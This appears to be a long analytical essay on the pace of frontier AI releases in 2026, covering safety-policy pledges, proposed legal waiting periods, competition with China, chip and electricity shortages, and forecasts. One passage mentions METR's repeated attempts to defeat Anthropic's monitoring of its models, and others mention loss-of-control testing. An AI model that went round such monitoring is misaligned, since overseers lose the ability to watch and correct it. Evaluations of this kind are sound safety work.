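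The revision of February 2026 went much further. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The pledge now also depends on rivals' progress, which Anthropic can't control as it can its own safeguards. The lead on Epoch's index had changed hands about every seven weeks since 2024. In a close race, the pledge may not stop development at all.

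Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining shows that the company may still slow down when it isn't obliged to. But rivals, regulators and investors can't plan around voluntary delays.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose capability thresholds shared by all developers. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman would measure capability mainly by perplexity, along with other evaluations. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

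Perplexity measures only the base model and hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a threshold based on it alone would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. The other evaluations would have had to detect it. Tech Trenches notes that OpenAI's post gives no number for any threshold, sets no timeline and names no enforcement body.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested a simpler limit. Developers could agree, with the backing of a new international organisation, to keep the growth of frontier capability below a set amount each year. Such a cap would be harder to avoid through small steps than a waiting period for each model, because small improvements count toward the same annual total as large ones. It would also make a developer stop once it reached the cap, even if its safety work was ahead of schedule.

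Amodei considers a similar choice in his November essay. CyberScoop reports that he is open to limiting the computing power that developers spend on AI research, but prefers to block the training or release of models whose safeguards haven't kept up. A developer can end a block by improving its safeguards, which gives it a reason to work on them. The effect of a limit on computing power is easier to predict. If research output is proportional to the square root of experiment compute, halving that compute would reduce output by 29%, however safe the developer's models were. Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds and suggests that a qualified agency, such as the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, should set them.

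### What existing laws require before release

A law delays a release if the developer must first wait for a set date or an approval, or finish work it would not otherwise have done. Publishing documents and reporting accidents take staff time, but a developer can usually prepare the documents while it tests the model.

California's SB 53 mostly imposes legal duties rather than a waiting period. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and report serious safety incidents. No official has to approve the model. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so a promise in it to delay unsafe models would become binding. But the developer writes the framework and can revise it. Zvi points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 separately from its Responsible Scaling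 Policy, which he takes as proof that a company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real".

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it can't explain any release gap in 2026. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups the act with SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency legislation and says Anthropic supported all three. He argues that transparency was the right aim while the dangers were still unclear but is no longer enough.

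The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and protect them against theft. The evaluations can lengthen a release schedule if a developer would otherwise have done less. But the Act sets no waiting period, and developers don't need the European Commission's approval before release. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine developers that refuse. These powers would rarely delay a launch unless the Commission already had concerns.

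The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, adds no waiting period either. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei welcomed the accord, but InfoCom's Greek-language *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his warning that just one company backing away from its voluntary promises would put the public at risk.

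None of these rules sets a minimum time between training a model and releasing it or using it in research. The clearest case of a government lengthening a release in 2026 was a request that led OpenAI to limit its preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners.

In June, Amodei proposed mandatory tests by qualified outsiders in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block a model's release, much as the US aviation regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft. His November essay proposes extending this power to training and internal use, which would limit the pace of development much more because it could also delay later models.

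Anthropic's lobbying in October was more modest. According to Tech Trenches, Politico reported on 16 October that the company had been promoting a draft bill in Congress, and the full text became public three days later. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked for a halt, and a federal judge in Washington would have had to approve it. The judge could have stopped a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than a billion dollars in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden some state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports, whereas Amodei now says states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

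Tech Trenches considers the private draft the better guide to what Anthropic wants, but the draft may have been an opening bid, written for what the old Congress might pass. Within days, and before Amodei published his new position, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change the language on state laws. The next Congress meets in January 2027, and CyberScoop reports that Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, has called AI regulation a top priority for their new majority. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei's essay names no bill, sponsor or committee for the waiting period.

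### Whether rivals would match a slowdown

Calls for AI developers to slow down together became prominent in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, setting common limits among developers in democratic countries, and eventually reaching an understanding with China. The essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter by employees of AI companies. Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also names Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as supporters.

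The argument holds only if rivals slow down too, the extra time makes AI safer, and the United States keeps its lead over China.

A developer that waits alone falls further behind the longer it waits. Under the table's strict assumptions, a developer that waited 14 days while its rival didn't would complete 1.6 fewer generations in a year, and one that waited 60 days would complete 4.1 fewer. With an r of 1.25, the losses would be 0.4 and 1.5. A company might accept the losses from a 14-day wait on its own, but it would hardly accept those from a 60-day wait. This is probably why Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait and asks for a law to impose 60 to 90 days.

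Amodei thinks good practices spread even without a law. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then nearly always become more interested in it. Zvi likes the idea but suspects some candidates name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give its rivals a false impression. A long waiting period would also be harder to spread this way than a new kind of test, since it slows the research that many recruits come to do.

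OpenAI says it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards, and that its pause in September came at a "real competitive cost". Developers can see when a rival releases a model, but not when it finished training the model or started using it in research. This makes it hard for them to trust and match a rival's promise to wait unless somebody inside each company can check that the promise is kept, which is one reason Amodei put evaluators first.

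In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. His example shows that a company can hold back without an agreement, but not that every company would, or that a company would if the delay threatened its position.

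An agreement could also be illegal, because competitors that jointly restrict what they produce risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei concedes that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the plan would protect Anthropic and other large companies from newcomers that can't afford to follow the same rules. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a related complaint long before this debate. Fortune reported in June 2025 that he had accused Amodei of believing AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, a view Amodei denied holding.

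A wait required by law avoids the antitrust problem, because the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything. The objection about newcomers is harder to dismiss. Amodei would apply the law only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small developer would be exempt until it caught up. It would then have to pay for testing and evaluators with far less money than Anthropic has, and wait the same 60 to 90 days. But while exempt, it could keep working at full speed as the leaders waited, which would help it catch up.

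Karpf (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) agrees that commercial competition leads to bad outcomes but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown that preserves everyone's position benefits the leader. That is a reason to keep Anthropic from writing the rules, but a rule that an independent agency wrote and enforced could still be good.

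### What the extra time would buy

Amodei now favours slowing down, but he thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. Current models do show these problems. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

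By that standard, the 14-day rule adds very little time, less than three months over Häggström's six generations even in the strict calculation. The proposed legal wait adds 12 to 18 months, which reaches the lower half of Amodei's target, but only if each generation depends on the one before. If research continues with older models during the waits, the delay is far smaller. With an r of 1.25, six waits of 60 days delay the sixth generation by about 72 days.

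The wait could still make AI safer without delaying capability much, because it would give evaluators a fixed period with each model before it influenced the next. In 60 to 90 days, METR could repeat its three-week attempts to defeat Anthropic's monitoring several times, with repairs in between. The benefit depends on what happens if evaluators find a problem. Zvi complains that Amodei's proposals for risk reports, tests and audits would do little to constrain developers. Major developers already test their models, he writes, and a company that wanted to game a risk report probably could. The agency's power to extend the wait would partly address this complaint, if the agency was willing to use it against a company with a finished product.

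Häggström wants developers to stop, as does Representative Greg Casar, at least for AI that humans can't control. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw such AI permanently. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are large, and he believes developers can make it safely. Zvi sees no explanation for the last belief, or for Amodei's confidence that Anthropic would notice if that belief were wrong. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, because if he wouldn't, the danger from other countries isn't his real objection.

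### The lead over China

Donald Trump has rejected a slowdown. According to Alberto, he said that "whoever wins AI wins", and InfoCom reports that he has cited the risk of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules.

Amodei's own estimates partly support this objection. He puts the American lead over Chinese developers at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, and wants an extra year or two for safety. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, a slowdown that long would use up the entire lead, while one short enough to leave a comfortable margin would give researchers only a few months.

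Both can hold only if China also slows down or the lead grows. Zvi thinks the lead is already larger than Amodei says, in the sense that matters most. Chinese developers may be able to reproduce an American model within months, but that doesn't mean they could push the frontier much further themselves. If they advance mainly by learning from American models, slower American progress gives them less to learn from. They might then catch up without pulling ahead, though nobody can test this while American companies stay in front.

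To lengthen the lead, Amodei wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off remote access from China to data centres, and act against unauthorised distillation of frontier models. He supports three bills to that end, which Zvi lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

These controls make an agreement with China harder to reach. Alberto reports that Beijing dismissed the September essay as a "Cold War playbook", and that the state-run Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei wants China to cooperate on the pace of AI while denying it the chips to compete, so to agree, Beijing would have to value the safety of a slower race more than its chance of catching up.

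## Chips, electricity and the capacity to serve users

American developers run short of chips too, although no government stops them from buying. A released model needs chips for as long as people use it, and those chips come from the same stock that the developer uses for experiments and training. A popular release can therefore slow work on the next model.

### One stock of chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve users and about half for research and development. In 2024, research and development had the larger share.

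The final training runs for released models use a small part of the research half. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put them at 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. If OpenAI's share was still about a tenth in 2025, its final training runs used about 5% of all its computing power, as much as a 10% rise in customer use would have needed.

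That yearly average understates the share of computing a run uses while it lasts. If a developer uses 5% of its year's computing on one three-month run, that run takes up a fifth of the fleet during those months.

Theory suggests a fairly even division of computing between training and inference. A developer can use more computing on training to get the same quality from a smaller model that needs less computing to run, or train less and use more computing on each answer. Suppose that halving the computing needed for answers means doubling the computing for training. Then 40 units of training and 10 of inference give the same quality as 20 of each, but use 50 units in total instead of 40. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* concludes that developers should use comparable amounts on the two, provided they can trade one for the other this flexibly. However,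 a developer has to choose a model's size before it knows how many people will want to use it.

In this invented example, a developer underestimates demand. It has 100 units of chips, with 40 serving users, 40 running experiments and 20 on a three-month training run. After it launches a model, user demand doubles to 80 units. The table assumes, as before, that research output is proportional to the square root of experiment compute.

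| Developer's choice | Users | Experiments | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | 40 | 40 | 20 | Run takes 3 months |
| Serve everyone and protect the run | 80 | 0 | 20 | Run is on time, experiments stop |
| Serve everyone and slow the run | 80 | 10 | 10 | Run takes 6 months, research output halves |
| Serve three quarters of demand | 60 | 20 | 20 | Run is on time, research output falls 29% |
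| Serve no more than before | 40 | 40 | 20 | Research is unharmed, half of demand goes unmet |

Only slowing the training run directly delays the next model. Cutting experiments doesn't change the release date, but it makes that model, or the one after it, weaker than it would have been.

The shortage is temporary if the developer keeps adding chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, the developer in the example would add the missing 40 units in about three months. But it had presumably meant to use those chips for bigger experiments and a bigger model, so the launch still takes computing power away from that work.

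### Demand that outran the plan

Anthropic had this problem in early 2026. Dario Amodei said the company had planned for tenfold growth a year, but revenue and usage grew 80-fold in the first quarter on an annualised basis, according to Fortune (2026). He gave this as the reason for the company's "difficulties with compute", as quoted by VentureBeat.

The annualised figure makes the surprise look larger than it was. Growth of 80x a year is about 3x a quarter, and 10x a year is about 1.8x a quarter, so demand at the end of March was roughly 1.7 times what Anthropic had planned for. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, gives revenue figures that fit this estimate. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and passed $30 billion in April. Demand 70% above plan is still enough to cause a serious shortage of capacity,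 because Anthropic can't get new data centres in a quarter.

Anthropic's service for developers was available 98.95% of the time over the 90 days to 8 April, so it was down for almost 23 hours. The usual standard for cloud companies, 99.99%, would have allowed 13 minutes of downtime. The founder of the software company Retool told the Journal that he preferred Anthropic's model but had moved to OpenAI because of the outages.

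In March, Anthropic also began to count use on weekday mornings, Pacific time, more heavily against subscribers' limits. It expected about 7% of users to hit limits they wouldn't have hit before, according to the notice in Geeky Gadgets' *Anthropic Quietly Tightens Claude’s Peak-Hour Session Usage Limits*. Weekly limits stayed the same, and for part of that month Anthropic doubled the allowance outside busy hours. It evidently had spare chips at those times, so part of the shortage was limited to busy hours. Research jobs can fill the quiet hours, but when users and experiments take turns on the same chips, the developer gets less out of each.

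OpenAI was also short of computing power. Its service for developers went from processing 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion by the end of March 2026. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, said that she spent much of her time looking for computing power available soon, and that the company was shelving projects for lack of it. OpenAI decided to take Sora, a video generator, offline on 26 April, partly to free chips for products built on the model codenamed Spud. GPT-5.5, which was probably Spud, came out on 23 April. In this case, OpenAI withdrew an older product instead of delaying the new model.

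### Fable 5 and three reasons for limiting one model

Anthropic and the US government limited the company's strongest models several times within a few months for different reasons, so it is easy to confuse limits due to capacity with limits due to safety.

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview in April for safety reasons. Days after Fable 5 came out in June, the US government restricted exports of the model and cut off users in other countries, citing national security. Mehta (2026) reported in *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* that the model had returned around the start of July, and that Anthropic planned to remove it from ordinary subscriptions on 8 July and charge for it by use.

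Financial Express' *Claude Fable 5’s access to be limited from today* (2026) attributes the planned limit to a lack of capacity, citing internal sources and statements from Anthropic's engineering leads. The form of the limit supports this explanation over a safety concern, because anyone could keep using Fable 5 by paying for each request, and payment doesn't reduce the risk a user poses.

Anthropic postponed the change several times before settling on a compromise that took effect on 20 July. Subscribers on its more expensive plans kept Fable 5 with reduced limits. Those on the cheaper plans got a single $100 credit and then had to pay for what they used. Anthropic said it had phased the launch because demand was unexpectedly high, Sood (2026) reports in *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all*. The end of a temporary bonus on 20 July also cut regular limits by a third,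 and subscribers could use only half of what remained on Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*. Their Fable 5 limit was therefore about a third of the full allowance during the bonus period.

A shortage of chips was probably not the only reason Anthropic limited Fable 5 in its subscription plans. The model cost $50 per million output tokens, so a $200 monthly fee would buy 4 million tokens at list price. Even a developer with plenty of chips might want to stop subscribers from using more than they pay for. In The Decoder's view, Anthropic kept the model in some plans because OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, which performed similarly at a third of the cost. If a rival's release could lead Anthropic to loosen the limit within two weeks, the limit was partly a decision about which customers should get the chips.

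The shortage may also have influenced Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview, which it announced in the same month that its service was failing so often. A company that can barely serve its existing users gives up less by withholding an expensive new model. Nothing suggests that the safety reasons were false, and outsiders can't tell how much the shortage mattered.

### Whether shortages have delayed releases

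In February 2025, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was out of GPUs (the chips that run AI models), and the company gave GPT-4.5 to subscribers on its most expensive plan before others. On 1 April, as a new image generator drew a rush of users, he told people to expect delays to new releases because of capacity problems. OpenAI released its o3 model on 16 April, so any delay to it after his warning lasted at most 15 days.

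In the other cases here, developers launched on time and then rationed the model. This is to be expected, because a new model needs no extra chips if it takes as much computing power to run as the one it replaces and people use it equally often. Capacity becomes a problem when the new model is bigger or attracts more use. With twice as many chips for customers in July 2026, Anthropic could have let more subscribers use Fable 5, but it had already released the model a month earlier.

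Comparing companies also suggests that total chips don't set the interval between releases, though there are too few companies to prove much. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI put OpenAI's computing power at 1.7 million equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip and Anthropic's at 1.2 million. The ranges overlap, but Epoch considers it almost certain that Anthropic was well behind. Yet by Segreto's count, Anthropic released flagships slightly more often than OpenAI in the following six months. Meta's AI laboratory had about 1 million equivalents, and Meta's releases had been getting rarer.

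A chip shortage can even bring a release forward, because a developer that is turning customers away has a strong reason to finish its cheaper models quickly. Every customer who switched from Fable 5 to the cheaper Opus 5, for example, freed some of Anthropic's chips.

Serving capacity influences how large a public model can be. A developer may finish a very large model, find that it lacks the capacity to offer it to everyone, and keep it for its own staff. If AI takes over more of the research, a developer may also gain more from using its chips for research than for serving customers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* presents a scenario in which the leading developer in 2027 devotes 35% of its computing to experiments, 20% to producing artificial training data and 5–10% to running the AI systems that do the research. Training runs get about a fifth. Outside customers also get about a fifth,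 compared with half for OpenAI's users in 2025. A developer could then release models to the public less often even if it had more chips than before.

### How developers make room

The quickest remedy is to move users to smaller models. Claude Opus can need up to five times the resources of the smaller Sonnet for similar tasks, according to Infobae's *Claude ajusta sus límites de uso* (2026). If half of the requests to Opus went to Sonnet instead, answering all of them would take up to 40% less computing.

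Engineers can also make a given model cheaper to run. Meta told investors in October 2026 that its Muse model was very compute-intensive, but it expected to improve the model's cost efficiency more than tenfold within a year. At a steady tenfold improvement a year, costs would halve about every three and a half months, which is roughly how long fleet growth took to cover the shortage in the invented example. Meta had an interest in promising this because it was explaining an expensive product to shareholders. Savings per token also disappear quickly when people switch from chatting to using agents, which need far more tokens for each job.

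Retiring an old model frees the chips that keep its parameters loaded, which sit partly idle when few people use it. The gain in capacity is smaller if the remaining users move to a successor that needs more computing power.

A staged rollout spreads initial demand over weeks. A developer can start with a small group, see how heavily people use the model, and widen access as more chips arrive. To outsiders, this looks the same as a rollout staged for safety, and a developer may have both motives.

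Developers also rent computing power from each other. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to take over Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis that xAI had built for its own models and that holds more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. If each chip counts as one H100, the deal adds 18% to the computing power that Epoch estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025. In July, Anthropic was also discussing a $10 billion lease of computing power from Meta for up to two years, according to a Reuters report cited in The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 access plans change from July 20*. Some developers evidently have chips that are worth more to a rival than to themselves, so the shortage partly reflects which companies hold the contracts.

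### Money, buildings and electricity

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $720–740 billion on capital investment in 2026, up from about $640 billion planned in January, according to company guidance collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Not all of this is for AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent that quarter, and much of the new capacity will go to customers other than AI developers.

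The top of the range fell slightly between July and October. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, not because it lacked money. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (quoted in Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

Scarcity has also raised prices. In the spring, the spot price of renting an Nvidia Blackwell chip for an hour rose from $2.75 to $4.08 in two months, The Decoder reported. At those rates, the cost of a 90-day run on 100,000 chips would have risen from $594 million to $881 million. Large developers mostly have longer contracts, so such an increase affects them later, when they need more chips than they reserved.

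How long a shortage lasts depends on what is missing.

| Source of capacity | Example | Time until it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Moving chips between uses, or tighter limits | Anthropic's peak-hour limits | Days |
| Renting a finished data centre | Colossus 1 | Weeks |
| Contracts for new capacity | 3.5 gigawatts for Anthropic from Google and Broadcom, starting in 2027 | Eight months or more |
| Leasing a data centre not yet finished | Meta's sites in Texas and Louisiana, from 2028 and 2029 | Two to three years |
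| New factories for processors or memory chips | | Several years |

OpenAI has released its main models 49 to 84 days apart since December 2025. In that time, a developer can change its computing capacity only by moving chips or renting finished buildings. The slower sources of capacity were mostly settled years earlier, and they determine how many large base models a developer can train over two or three years and how big each can be. A late data centre can delay the model that depends on it while smaller releases continue.

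Memory shortages are also slow to fix. AI chips need fast memory that only three companies make in quantity, and a new plant takes years to build, so spending more can't relieve a shortage in the time between model releases. Buyers can outbid each other for the existing supply, but that shifts the shortage to those who pay less.

Electricity is also a slow limit, but a less strict one. OpenAI's fleet drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the fleet's computing power rose 17-fold over those two years, so each watt supported roughly a third more computing every year, mainly because newer chips are more efficient. A developer that couldn't get new grid connections could still grow by about a third a year if it replaced its chips, but that is far below OpenAI's average growth of about fourfold a year. If a state stopped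 approving new data centres, it would affect models planned for sites that hadn't yet opened.

### Whether customers can absorb new models

Customers might also limit releases if they are too busy with the last model to want the next. The shortages of 2026 are evidence against this, because a developer that has to turn users away has enough demand for its models. The shortages don't show whether those users get much done with the models.

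*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The measure was merged pull requests, which are code changes added to the product after someone has checked them. The company reached that target after ten months. By April 2026 it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

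The company coped by having people review a smaller share of pull requests, down from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and AI reviewers covered 84% by the end. The company didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before, which is mildly reassuring, but that figure wouldn't include faults that take longer to surface. AI was responsible for only part of the increase. The main estimate is that adopting and using it made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure.

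Three new Claude models came out during the study, but He and colleagues couldn't separate a jump in output after each release from the general rise. A made-up release they tested in August 2025, a month without a new model, appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Output grew with the time each developer had spent using AI, so the company was still learning to use one model when the next arrived.

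Even so, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Anthropic earned this money long before the company had worked out how to review the code. Most other customers have probably adopted the tools more slowly and spent less, because this company gave its staff unlimited access.

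*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub. Those who had adopted every kind of AI coding tool made 180% more code changes, worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more software releases. App stores received more new apps, but total use of new apps didn't increase.

They explain the shrinking effect by how poorly AI's output substitutes for human effort later in the process. Their estimate of that substitution, an elasticity of 0.25, can go into a simple formula in which code and human work count equally:

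output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

Code and human work both start at 1 in this example. With 2.8 times as much code and the same amount of human work, output rises by 24%, and even with unlimited code it rises by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, and the full model has several stages. Still, the example shows why better coding tools can add so little when people have to review and publish the result.

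These studies explain why new models can take a long time to affect the economy, but they don't show that customers who are slow to adopt them delay releases. A company that changes models once a year can skip the versions in between and get all their improvements at once. The developer still has reason to release each version, because other customers, like Retool, will switch to a competitor when it suits them.

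Slow absorption of AI could still limit developers eventually by reducing the money available for chips. The four big spenders' combined free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell 70% in a year, to $62 billion for the twelve months to September. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from companies like these. Fitzgerald still thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, so investors have not yet forced a cut. If customers keep paying for AI without earning more from it, and then stop paying, developers will have less to spend on training large base models.

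## Whether the gaps between releases can keep shrinking

If investors keep paying for chips, it is tempting to extend the trend of recent years and expect ever more frequent releases. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The gaps have shrunk in a sense that matters.
2. The causes of the shrinking will continue.
3. No stage of the work has a minimum duration close to the present gap.
4. Neither developers nor governments will add waits.

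### Testing the premises

Shortening the gaps between releases further would help customers only a little, and less than the release counts suggest. A new model sets a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index about every seven weeks, so someone who always uses the leading model is on average about three and a half weeks behind someone who gets every improvement immediately. The top score rises 15 points a year, which makes that delay worth about 1 point. Halving the gap would recover half a point, and halving it again would recover another quarter. Customers can gain more if research speeds up or if developers release finished models sooner, and neither requires more frequent releases.

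Some causes of the shrinking can't be repeated, since a developer can switch from annual flagship releases to smaller, more frequent ones only once. AI could continue to help with research, but Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this help has to keep growing just to maintain the present pace. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and companies are hiring people at about the same rate as before, so AI has to do the extra work.

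Cotra estimates that AI had to speed up researchers' work 4 to 9 times to double Anthropic's overall pace. Because training compute also contributes to progress, algorithms had to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. If experiments matter as much as labour, researchers' work had to speed up by the square of that. She puts the required speed-up at perhaps tenfold a few months later, with the easy ideas gone. This is close to the 12-fold gain in Anthropic's staff polls, but both numbers are so uncertain that the match could be a coincidence.

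The earlier formula for research progress gives a similar result. If each doubling of efficiency takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, then after four doublings researchers must be about five times as productive as they were at the start to keep the doublings evenly spaced. If the help researchers get stayed at its present level, progress would slow again.

The premise about minimum durations holds up better, since several models can go through a stage at once. The price is a larger number of unfinished models:

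models in progress = latency ÷ gap

In the invented schedule, a latency of 10.5 months and a gap of three months mean the developer has 10.5 ÷ 3, or 3.5, models in progress. If the gap fell to one month and latency stayed the same, it would have more than ten. It would have planned most of them before learning how well its newest released model worked for users. A fault in a shared training environment could also halt several at once, as happened at OpenAI in September 2026.

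The premise about waits was already false by the end of 2026, and more waits may follow. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Two days before the Axios report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a limit on the most powerful systems until developers can control them reliably.

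Not every wait lengthens the gaps, though. One that doesn't hold up work on the next model only makes each release later.

### How removing one limit exposes another

Suppose AI speeds up research, pretraining and post-training in the invented schedule with three research groups, but testing and safeguards still take one month and rollout half a month.

| Speed of research and training | Latency | Testing's share of latency | Gap | Limiting stage |
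|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 10.5 months | 10% | 3 months | Pretraining |
| 2 times | 6 months | 17% | 1.5 months | Pretraining |
| 4 times | 3.75 months | 27% | 1 month | Testing |
| 10 times | 2.4 months | 42% | 1 month | Testing |

Testing's share of the latency grows from a tenth to two fifths, even though no test takes longer. Once research and training are more than three times as fast as before, testing also determines the gap between releases, so speeding up research further doesn't shorten it.

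With research and training ten times as fast, a second testing team would halve the gap between releases to half a month, though it would have made no difference at their original speed. A third team wouldn't shorten the gap further, because rollout also takes half a month. The developer would then have to get models to users faster, which might mean more chips.

The shift also increases the pressure to shorten testing. Halving the testing month saves 5% of the latency at the original speed and 21% when everything before it is ten times as fast. A manager in a hurry then has about four times as much reason to cut the tests, even though they are just as useful. AI will probably speed up some of the testing too, so the real shift should be slower than in the table.

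AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, revised its forecasting model in the summer of 2026. In the new version, improvements to methods take effect only after a training run, which makes very rapid progress less likely. One of its forecasters, Brendan Halstead, also allowed for unforeseen delays, because real AI research has many more interacting stages than the model does. In about a quarter of his simulations, he required the step from AI that can replace a company's programmers to AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work to take at least six months.

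Halstead also thinks alignment could become the limit. If models' technical skill grows faster than their reliability, researchers will have to keep checking work that the models could otherwise do alone. More technical skill would then do little to increase the pace.

### The smallest step worth releasing

At 15 points a year, a new leader on Epoch's index that arrives seven weeks after the previous one scores about 2 points higher. If the gap between leaders halves and the rate stays the same, the difference falls to about 1 point. The uncertainty in individual scores is at least that large, so a 1-point gain could easily be measurement error.

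Suppose each score is accurate to within 1.5 points nine times out of ten, and the errors are independent. A model that scores 2 points higher than its predecessor then has about a 6% chance of actually being worse. With a 1-point lead, the chance is 22%, and with a half-point lead it is 35%. These chances may be lower for two models from the same developer, since some errors will affect both scores equally.

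Customers have a harder time checking an improvement on their own work. Suppose the current model completes 80% of a customer's tasks. To have an 80% chance of confirming a rise to 82%, at the usual 5% significance level, the customer needs to run about 6,000 tasks with each model. A rise to 81% takes about 25,000. If releases come twice as often and each improves half as much, each check needs about four times as many tasks, and the yearly work increases about eightfold. Most customers will stop checking long before that and either trust the developer or skip versions.

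A small release can still be useful. A new version might cost less, respond faster or fix a fault without scoring any higher, and a large gain in one subject may barely change an average over many benchmarks. But such a release is hard to distinguish from an ordinary software update, and counting it is a poor way to measure progress at the frontier.

If 2 points is the smallest step worth counting, the shortest meaningful gap is

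2 points ÷ points gained per year

or seven weeks at the present public rate. Developers can release more often than that, but the gaps between noticeable improvements will shrink only if the models improve faster.

### Forecasts of the pace

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), Toby Ord said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought developers could increase the computing power used for reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched the amount used for pretraining, and then perhaps tenfold again, because GPT-4.5 had shown that they could afford larger runs. After that, further gains would need much larger total budgets. He left open the possibility that a new method would restart the growth.

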